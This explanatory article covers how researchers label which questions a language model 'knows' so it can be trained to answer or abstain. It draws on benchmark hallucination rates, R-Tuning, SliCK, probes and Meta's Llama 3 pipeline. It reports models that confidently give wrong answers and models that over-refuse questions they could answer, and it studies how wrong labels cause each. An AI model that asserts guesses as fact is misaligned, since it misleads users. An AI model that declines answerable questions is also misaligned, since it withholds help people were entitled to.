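# Determining what a language model knows in order to label honesty training data

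## Why honesty training needs labels for what one model knows

A language model answers a factual question by producing likely text, and it can do so even if it did not learn the fact in training. It then often gives a wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination, in the same fluent and confident style as a right one. Developers can instead train the model to respond with "I don't know", which is called an abstention. This is part of honesty training, which aims to make what models assert match what they know.

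*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2023) takes its definition of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius. An honest model answers the questions it knows and admits when it does not know. A model that abstained from every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. Training a model to abstain in the right places therefore requires first deciding which questions that model can answer. Developers record each decision as a knowledge label, which marks a question as "known" or "unknown" for one particular model.

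The research here mostly concerns closed-book question answering, in which a model answers using only its parameters (the numerical values set during training), without documents or a search engine. A model that can search still has to recognize that it lacks a fact, or it has no reason to look it up, and it needs some knowledge to look in the right place. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an AI benchmarking company's launch article for a test, gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will find nothing useful.

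### How often current models guess

Guessing is still common among the leading models of late 2026, and they differ enormously in how much of it they do. The current version of the AA-Omniscience test, v1.1, puts 3,000 questions on 42 topics to each model, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a second language model then compares each response with the reference answer (the answer that the dataset gives as correct) and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. From these grades the company computes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

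hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it leaves out correct answers.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra. These are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Argon answered 48% of the test correctly, so its rate is 4% of the remaining 52%, or about two wrong answers per hundred questions.

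How much a model knows and how readily it guesses are largely separate matters. When the test was new, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found GPT-5 and Grok 4 level at the top for accuracy, with 39% of answers correct, but with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The two properties can also offset each other. The test's overall score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves an abstention at zero. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows GPT-6 Astra with 63% of answers correct and Argon with only 50%, yet their overall scores were 43 and 42, because Argon guessed so much less. (Argon's hallucination rate on that version was 15%. The company has since removed the easiest questions, added new ones and revised others, so a figure from one version does not compare directly with a figure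 from the other.)

Models may guess partly because of how they are tested. Most evaluations give credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis argues that this encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. That would not explain why one leading model guesses so much more than another. Artificial Analysis's reports give no cause for the gap between 59% and 4%, and they do not show that Google has better knowledge labels than OpenAI, or that either company uses such labels.

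### One question through the pipeline

The simplest remedy, telling the model in the prompt to say so when it does not know, needs no labels. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model from 2023. The instruction turned some wrong answers into abstentions, but many wrong answers remained, and the model also declined many questions that it could have answered. Yang and colleagues likewise found prompting insufficient for the Llama 2 chat models, and warned that the results shift with the wording of the prompt. Newer models follow instructions far better, but these results explain why both groups turned to training, which requires examples of the right behaviour for each question.

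Cheng and colleagues first asked a model questions from TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions with reference answers. One such question might be "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?", with the reference answer "Ouagadougou". A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore collected ten responses to each question.

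A program then grades each response by checking whether it contains the reference answer. The method is crude, but earlier work found that it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA. If "Ouagadougou" appears in all ten responses, the model's sampled accuracy on this question is 10 out of 10.

The developer then labels the question known if that number, the sampled accuracy, is at or above a cutoff called the known threshold, and unknown otherwise. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0 in their main experiments, so a single answer of "Bamako" (the capital of Mali) among the ten responses would have made the question unknown.

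The label determines the training target, which is the response the model should learn to give. For a known question, the target is one of the model's own correct responses. For an unknown question, it is a fixed statement that the model does not know the answer. Yang and colleagues built their training set of 8,000 TriviaQA questions in nearly the same way. They also tried a version that adds a statement of confidence to the start of the target for a known question. If nine of the model's ten responses were correct, for example, the target is "I'm about 90% confident" followed by the answer.

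The last step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small, specialised dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model each question with its target and adjusts the parameters to make the target a more probable response. In preference training, the developer supplies two responses to each question, marks one as better, and adjusts the parameters to favour it over the other. The developer uses the knowledge labels to choose which response to mark as better. Cheng and colleagues ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for each known question, and "I don't know" above one of the model's wrong answers for each unknown question.

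In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced the number of wrong answers, but it also made the model decline questions that it had been able to answer. Direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, recovered some of those answers. When used alone, however, it sometimes left the model unable to reproduce the refusal sentence properly, so the researchers had to mix some of the supervised objective back in.

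### Why one model's labels do not fit another

Fine-tuning a model to avoid harmful responses looks much like training it to be honest. In both cases, developers collect prompts, label the responses, and train on the labels. Yang and colleagues say the difference is in who or what determines the label. People decide what counts as harmful. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, training tries to raise a value that is 1 if *y* is harmless and 0 if it is not, and this definition does not depend on the model. Working instructions for a nerve agent are harmful whichever model wrote them. People disagree over borderline cases, but a developer who has settled on a label can reuse it for later models.

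For honesty the same authors need an extra term. They first sort responses with a function *c*(*x*, *y*), which equals 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. A second function, *k*(*x*), is the knowledge label: 1 if the model knows the answer to *x*, and −1 if it does not. The value of a response is then

*v*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *k*(*x*) · *c*(*x*, *y*) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

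Under this definition, a response counts as honest only if the product is 1, which happens when the model correctly answers a known question or abstains on an unknown one. A wrong answer gives 0 whatever the label. A correct answer to an unknown question gives −1, so a lucky guess does not count as honest.

The label depends on the model only through *k*. If a large model answers "Ouagadougou" ten times out of ten and a small one answers "Bamako" in six of its responses, the large model should learn to answer and the small one to abstain, even though the question and the reference answer are identical. A dataset written by someone who put "I don't know" beside the questions that seemed difficult would be wrong for at least one of these models. Labels can also differ between models that are closer in ability. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and Gemini 4 Argon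 got 48%, so if one correct answer is enough to count as knowing, at least a tenth of the questions need different labels for the two models.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why labels for what a model knows can't be based on whether its training text contained the relevant fact. Most developers do not disclose that text, and even a model that has fitted its training data perfectly may be unable to use a fact from it to answer a question. They instead judge by the model's answers, which is only one of several competing definitions of knowing. The label is also specific to a version of the model. Meta trained the final Llama 2 chat model in five successive rounds, and Yang and colleagues use *k* to describe the model as it stands before the next round.

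### Four outcomes and two kinds of wrong label

Once each question has a label, a developer can sort what the trained model does with it. Cheng and colleagues use four categories:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | Known and answered: the user gets a correct answer | Known and refused: the user loses an answer the model could have given |
| **Unknown question** | Unknown and answered wrongly: a hallucination | Unknown and refused: the user learns that the model cannot help |

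Honesty training tries to move questions into the top left and bottom right cells. Llama-2-7b-chat almost never abstained before training, so nearly all its failures were hallucinations. Cheng and colleagues report that after training, up to 78.96% of the test questions were in those two cells, which leaves about one in five in the wrong place even in the best case. Supervised fine-tuning worked better on the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family than on the small one, by 5.8 percentage points.

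The top right cell, over-refusal, is the easiest to overlook. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience does not show it, because an abstention lowers the rate whether or not the model could have answered. A model that refused all 3,000 questions would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%, but its accuracy would also be zero, so the two figures should be read together. Yang and colleagues measure the two failures separately by comparing the model before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the new model's abstention rate on questions the old model answered correctly, and their prudence score is its abstention rate on questions neither model answers correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that always refuses scores 1 on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and a model that never refuses scores 0 on both,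 so each gets an honesty score of 0.5.

Wrong labels push a model toward one failure or the other. Suppose a developer asks the small model for the capital of Burkina Faso only once, and it happens to answer "Ouagadougou". The developer labels the question as known and adds it to the training set with a flat statement of the capital as its target. The statement is true, but the model would have said "Bamako" on most other attempts, so the example reinforces an unhedged answer when the model has no reliable one. Enough examples like it train the model to guess, and on other questions the guesses will be wrong. Some researchers argue that imitating a better-informed writer's answers has the same effect. Preference training makes the damage more direct, since the pair for this question ranks the lucky guess above "I don't know".

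A false "unknown" teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer. If the large model spells Ouagadougou "Wagadugu" in all ten responses, a program that searches for the standard spelling will mark them all wrong, and the model will be trained to say it doesn't know the answer. The refusals may also spread to other questions. Cheng and colleagues found that the more questions they labelled unknown, the more readily the trained model refused questions in general. Their strict threshold produced many such labels, because it counted a question as unknown even when nine of ten responses were correct. Whether that label is an error depends on how one defines knowing.

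## Three definitions of what a model knows

Researchers use three definitions of knowing. Under the behavioural definition, a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer when asked. Under the internal definition, it knows the fact if some calculation on its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) scores right answers above wrong ones, whatever the model says. Under the exposure definition, it knows the fact if the fact appeared in its pretraining data, the text it first learned from.

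The same question can get different labels under the three definitions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so the behavioural label is "unknown". But a classifier that reads the model's activations ranks both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer, so the internal label is "known". The exposure label depends on whether Gemma's training text described the bus, and Google has not published that text.

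### What the model answers

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. made behavioural labels from a model's repeated responses. The behavioural definition of knowledge matches what a user sees, but it doesn't specify which wording of the question counts or whether the model may reason before it answers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much such choices matter. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to each prompt from each of 13 models. For a prompt *q*, they write *g*(*q*) for the share of gradable responses that are correct, and they use it to define two levels of knowledge:

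- A model *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears.
- A model *knows* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two of these run in the direction of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

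GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two of the leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first and 11–12% with reasoning. Reverse questions were harder. GPT-5 could answer 83% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it encoded, and reasoning closed most of that gap.

Surprisingly, reasoning helps models recall facts that cannot be deduced, such as where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on simple factual questions in *Thinking to Recall*, including correct answers that were effectively out of reach without reasoning. Models do not reason in the most useful way by default, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more. A behavioural label therefore describes a model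 under one way of asking. If a developer collects responses with reasoning off and then releases the model with reasoning on, many of the "unknown" labels will already be out of date at release.

### What the model's activations rank highest

The score behind the Volvo example does not depend on any single response. Gekhman and colleagues start from a list of plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and a function *S* that gives each answer a score. They then pair every correct answer with every wrong one:

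*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used one wording for each. Random scores would give an average *K* of 0.5, and the researchers treat a *K* of 1 as perfect knowledge. For the Volvo question there are two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

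| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

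When the answers are ranked by how likely the model is to generate them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so *K* is 3/8. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when prompted with the question and a proposed answer. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" ranks above two. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. It ranks all eight pairs correctly.

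The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so a perfect *K* shows that the answers are in the right order but gives little information about confidence. A perfect *K* can also happen by luck, since the two correct answers would take the top two places one time in 15 if the six answers were in random order. The averages over many questions are better evidence than any single case.

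For those averages, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. They drew 1,000 responses to each question from three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B), and a fourth model graded them. If the reference answer was missing, they added it. They then compared the probe with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). When an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

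The probe had a higher *K* than the best external score for every model and every subject. The average gap was 40% in relative terms (for example, 0.70 against 0.50), with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Drawing 1,000 responses instead of ten would not have changed the behavioural label on these questions.

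This knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the model's own responses, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but a developer who doesn't have the answer can't add it.

### How far to trust the internal definition

Whether knowledge counts as hidden depends on which external scores the probe is compared with. The formal definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but the experiments included only three. P(True) was always the best of the three, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. A better external score might shrink the gap for the other models too.

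Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The model was so biased toward "yes" that this difference never changed its answer, and correcting for the bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

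This does not explain away the result of *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and a constant lean toward one answer leaves that order unchanged. The probe also beat P(True), which comes from the same kind of output comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend as a baseline. A bigger problem for probes in general is their finding that when models wrote out their conclusions freely, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. But one-line answers such as "BMW" and "Volvo" leave less room for such shortcuts, and Villuri and colleagues tested synthetic logic problems, not facts.

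A more practical difficulty for labeling is that different methods of reading the activations disagree about individual questions. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions on which eight small models failed to rank the first token of the right answer highest. They used three methods to check whether that token was still readable in the middle layers, meaning that it outscored the first tokens of other answers of the same type. Depending on the model and the method, 23–43% of the failures were readable, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16%. A control probe trained on random labels still flagged 10–15%. The real probe found two to three times as many as the control, so the middle layers do seem to contain some information about the right answer, but whether a question counts as "known internally" depends on the method used.

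It is also unclear what these methods detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. A model that has often read "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and internally this looks much like a correct recollection. For errors of this type in Llama 3 8B, detection methods had AUCs of 0.48–0.69, compared with 0.86–0.93 for errors without a strong association. "BMW" for the B58 looks like an error of the first type, but the probe still distinguished it from the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues had trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same question, which may have helped.

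Calderon and colleagues interpret hidden knowledge more simply, as facts the model can recall only in the right context. If they are right, a better prompt might get the model to state some of the facts that a probe finds.

### What the model read

Most training data is secret, so in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) used Pythia, an older family of models with public pretraining data. They searched this data in two stages for documents that answer TriviaQA questions.

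The first stage looks for matching words. For the capital of Burkina Faso, the program would retrieve documents that contain both "Burkina Faso" and "Ouagadougou". A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads up to 100 of them and judges whether each is sufficient to get the answer. A single yes makes the question "answerable". If every verdict is no, the second stage retrieves the ten passages closest in meaning to the question, even if they use different words, and the same model judges those. A question with no yes from either stage is "unanswerable". (The researchers discarded the few questions, under 1%, that had more than 100 matching documents and no yes among the first 100.)

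To check the judge, the researchers had ten university students assess 700 combinations of question, answer and document. The judge's assessments matched the students' 82.8% of the time, while two students assessing the same item agreed 89.5% of the time. That is reasonable for a single document, but one mistaken yes among as many as 110 documents is enough to make a question count as answerable, so the labels probably err toward "known".

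Kusuma and colleagues use these labels to criticize Cheng and colleagues' rule that a question counts as known only if all sampled responses are correct. They report that 94.7% of the questions labeled unanswerable under this rule are answerable, and conclude that the rule measures inconsistency rather than lack of knowledge.

The 94.7% figure does not support that conclusion, because 94.7% of all the questions in their test set (10,672 of 11,266) have a supporting document. A random selection of questions would have given about the same figure, so it is not evidence about the questions that fail the rule in particular. A supporting document also shows only that the model had an opportunity to learn the fact. When Kusuma and colleagues simply prompted the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it answered 31.3% of the answerable questions correctly. That leaves about 7,300 questions that it did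 not answer correctly even though the answers were in its training text. The behavioural and exposure definitions therefore disagree on many questions, but this is not evidence that the behavioural labels are wrong.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found a similar gap in nanochat, another family of small models with open training data. They tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. On questions with a supporting document in the training data, models of about 2 billion parameters got 20–25% exactly right, and models of 561 million parameters got less than 1%. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on facts that appeared in more than 50 documents as on facts that appeared in one to five. On questions without a supporting document, a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.8%. A model therefore almost certainly cannot supply a fact that is missing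 from its training data, and it may well fail to supply one that is present. The exposure labels were also identical for the small and large models, which is a serious flaw in a label meant to describe one particular model.

### Which definition suits which purpose

The behavioural definition fits best for teaching a model when to abstain, because the user gets the model's answer, not its activations or training data. Suppose a developer trusted the probe and labelled the Volvo question as known. The training target is usually one of the model's own correct responses, but "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 responses and "Volvo" was rare. The model would keep saying "BMW" unless further training made the right answer easier to produce.

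One of Kusuma and colleagues' own experiments suggests that exposure labels are worse for this purpose. They fine-tuned Pythia to answer the answerable questions and refuse the rest. About 95% of the training questions were answerable, so the model saw few examples of refusal. After fine-tuning, about 61% of the answers it gave to test questions were still wrong.

The internal definition is more useful for finding out what better prompting or training might elicit from a model. It also matters for safety, since a model could reveal sensitive information that ordinary questions had failed to draw out. Some researchers use probes to make training labels. Because readers disagree, this requires other evidence that the probe's output is right on each question.

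Checking exposure helps explain a failure that a behavioural test has found. If the fact is missing from the training data, the developer can add it or give the model a search tool. If the fact is there, the model may be failing to recall it. Kusuma and colleagues raised the share of answerable questions that Pythia got right to 54.9% by retrieving passages from its pretraining data and training it to use them, though this is no longer closed-book question answering. When the training data is private, the encoding prompts of Calderon and colleagues are a rough substitute for checking it, because a model that can complete the original passage but cannot answer the question has evidently stored the fact.

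## Labels from comparing the model's answers with a reference answer

The most direct way to find out whether a model can answer a question is to ask it and compare its response with a reference answer. Most builders of honesty training data do some version of this, but they give the model anywhere from one to 170 attempts.

### One attempt per question

R-Tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, gives the model a single attempt. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, carried it out in four steps:

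1. They asked a pretrained model every question in a training set once.
2. They compared each response with the reference answer. Questions with a match went into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. They wrote a target for each question. It starts with the reference answer and continues with a follow-up question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" It ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
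4. They fine-tuned the model on both sets together.

If a model answers "Bamako" when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, its training target is the correct answer, "Ouagadougou", then a follow-up question and "I am unsure". This trains the model to express doubt, but also to give an answer it did not know.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary abstention training, which replaces the reference answer to uncertain questions with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown." They preferred the first version because replacement throws away correct answers that could be useful in training. Replacement also produces a model that either answers or refuses, whereas a model trained the first way gives both an answer and a degree of certainty, so its answers can be ranked by confidence.

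They scored that ranking by average precision, which is calculated by finding, for each correct answer, the share of answers ranked at or above it that are correct, and then averaging these shares. If a model gives three answers and only the middle-ranked one is wrong, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 83%. If the wrong answer were ranked last, it would be 100%. The score also tends to rise when a model simply gets more answers right, so it does not measure self-knowledge alone.

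The tests used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers trained on half the subject areas in each set and tested on both halves. The first number in each cell is the average precision of R-Tuning, and the second is that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions with the reference answers alone:

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
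|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / **78.08** | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.75 / **26.08** | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in ten of the twelve comparisons and worse in the two marked in bold. Most of the gains are small, and the only ones above three points are for the 13-billion-parameter model. Two of those look large partly because ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on that model than on the 7-billion-parameter one.

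A single attempt can make a lucky guess look like knowledge, as in the MMLU results for OpenLLaMA 3B. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Before training, the model got 21% and 25% right on the two halves, so its "certain" set must have consisted largely of lucky guesses. Training on that set made almost no difference.

The replacement version made the 13-billion-parameter model far more reliable when it answered, but it also led the model to give far fewer right answers. On the ParaRel subjects it had trained on, the model answered 44% of the test questions and got 87% of those right. The model with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 67% right. Replacement cut wrong answers from 33% to 6% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 67% to 38%, so the model lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. The labels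 probably contributed to this loss. The pretrained model had answered only 42% of these questions correctly, so a single attempt before training would mark many questions as unknown that the model could answer after some ordinary fine-tuning.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning as one of its two refusal methods because other researchers had adopted it so widely. R-Tuning's main method asks the model each question once and compares its answer with the reference answer. The R-Tuning paper also includes a variant that needs no reference answers and instead checks whether several responses agree. *KARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes R-Tuning as if this variant were the main method.

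### Ten attempts, and three ways to use them

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a label based on one attempt is equally likely to be "known" or "unknown". Yang and colleagues instead used ten responses per question and counted the question as known if at least one was correct. Cheng and colleagues also used ten responses but required all ten to be correct. A question that the model gets right five times out of ten is therefore known under Yang and colleagues' rule but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' rule.

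Cheng and colleagues built their training and development data from all 87,622 questions in TriviaQA's training set, and their test data from another 11,313. Under their strict rule, 45% of the test questions counted as known to Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 25% of the questions in a second test set, Natural Questions. For preference training, they first fine-tuned the model on half of the labelled data, then collected its responses to the questions in the other half. The rejected wrong answers were therefore mistakes the model made after this fine-tuning, but the labels still described the original model.

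Yang and colleagues selected their 8,000 questions so that the model had answered half of them correctly at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. They then drew the ten responses at temperature 1. They report that the model could hardly be expected to know the answers to about 25% of the selected questions. This suggests that about half of the questions it had failed at temperature 0 counted as "known" after ten more tries.

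They compared three ways of turning the ten responses into training targets:

- **ABSOLUTE** uses only the label, with a correct response as the target for a known question and a fixed apology for an unknown one.
- **CONFIDENCE** uses the same labels but adds the sampled accuracy to the target for a known question, either as a percentage or in words. The wording ranges from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that".
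- **MULTISAMPLE** turns every response into a separate training example. It keeps the correct responses and replaces the wrong ones with the apology. A question with nine correct responses out of ten gives nine examples of answering and one of abstaining.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-chat 13B on TriviaQA, in percent. Higher prudence means more justified abstentions, and higher over-conservativeness means more over-refusal.

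| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| CONFIDENCE (percentage) | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| CONFIDENCE (words) | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Comparing ABSOLUTE and CONFIDENCE is the most informative because both divide questions into known and unknown in the same way. Adding the sampled accuracy to the targets raised prudence by 11 to 13 points and over-conservativeness by less than three. A yes-or-no label treats a question with one correct sampled response and a question with ten as equally known, so it discards information that the model can learn from.

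The difference was even larger on 1,000 questions asking who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. The model declined 34% of them after training with ABSOLUTE and 86% with MULTISAMPLE. With CONFIDENCE, it declined 87% in the version that uses percentages and 80% in the version that uses words.

The advantage of MULTISAMPLE is harder to interpret because its training data contain more abstentions, and raising ABSOLUTE's low threshold would also have added some. If two of ten responses are correct, ABSOLUTE at this threshold trains the model to answer, while MULTISAMPLE gives it eight examples of abstaining and two of answering. On the unambiguous part of Natural Questions, MULTISAMPLE again had the highest honesty score, but the model trained with it declined 24% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 10%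 for ABSOLUTE.

### 170 attempts and four categories

The most thorough labels of this kind come from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author as *Inside-Out*. The researchers studied what happens when fine-tuning data contain facts that a model has not learned, so they needed to be confident about each question's label. They called their labeling procedure SliCK, for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge", and applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023.

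PaLM 2-S was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt had to show it what an answer looks like. The researchers put four solved examples of the same type before each question. If the question was "Where is Benedict located?", the examples also asked where something was located. The choice of examples affects the answer, so they repeated the process with ten randomly chosen sets of four. For each set they collected

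- one greedy answer, meaning an answer at temperature 0, and
- 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5.

That makes 10 × (1 + 16) = 170 answers per question. A program compared each one with the reference answer and accepted only an exact match. The researchers then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Example (reference answer) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
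| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

(The counts for the training questions alone work out slightly differently, at 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%.)

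The shares vary widely with the type of question. 71% of the training questions about which country something was created in were HighlyKnown, compared with only 3% of those about which music label represents an artist. A model trained to abstain could therefore learn to refuse questions about music labels in general instead of learning to recognize which ones it can answer.

To check the categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model and tested it on questions whose people, places and answers did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning could not have taught it those facts. If it then answered many "Unknown" questions correctly, the label must have been wrong. They did this with five different mixtures of training questions, and when they stopped training at the best point, the accuracy of the five models fell into clearly separate ranges:

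- HighlyKnown: 95.0–98.7%
- MaybeKnown: 52.9–69.9%
- WeaklyKnown: 6.5–14.1%
- Unknown: 0.4–1.8%

Accuracy on the Unknown questions never exceeded 3.2%, even with much longer training. Using fewer than ten sets of examples gave worse labels, since the fine-tuned model could answer more of the questions labelled Unknown. Labelling questions by the P(True) score of the reference answer had the same problem, although the researchers describe that comparison as preliminary.

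This is good evidence that the "Unknown" label was informative about what this model knew, at least for this style of question. It does not show that the model lacked the fact entirely, since another wording or some reasoning might still have produced the answer. The study tested only one model because labelling the full dataset required more than 15 million answers.

The check also gives reason to doubt that WeaklyKnown questions, at the lenient end of the scale, should count as known. Gekhman and colleagues count them, reasoning that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. But their fine-tuned models got these questions wrong more than four times in five. The example in the table also looks much like guessing, since the model's answers for Scott McGrew's profession included film director, actor and musician as well as journalist. A developer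 who trained a model to answer such questions without hedging would mostly be training it to give wrong answers.

### Questions written from the training text

All of these methods start from an existing set of questions and answers. Meta instead generated questions from the text its model had read. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, describes six steps:

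1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it.
3. Collect several responses from Llama 3 to that question.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is informative.
6. If the responses are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal as the training target.

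For example, the model might write a question about the capital of Burkina Faso from a passage about the country. If it then wrongly named Bamako in every response, it would learn to decline the question. The informativeness test separates confident errors like this one from vague responses, which may also be incorrect but are not hallucinations that need correcting.

The procedure combines two definitions of knowledge. The passage shows that the model had a chance to learn the fact, and the responses show whether the model can produce it. A developer can make as many questions as the pretraining data allow, without paying people to write reference answers. But the passage may be wrong, since pretraining data are not always accurate. Meta acknowledged this and collected a limited amount of separate labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

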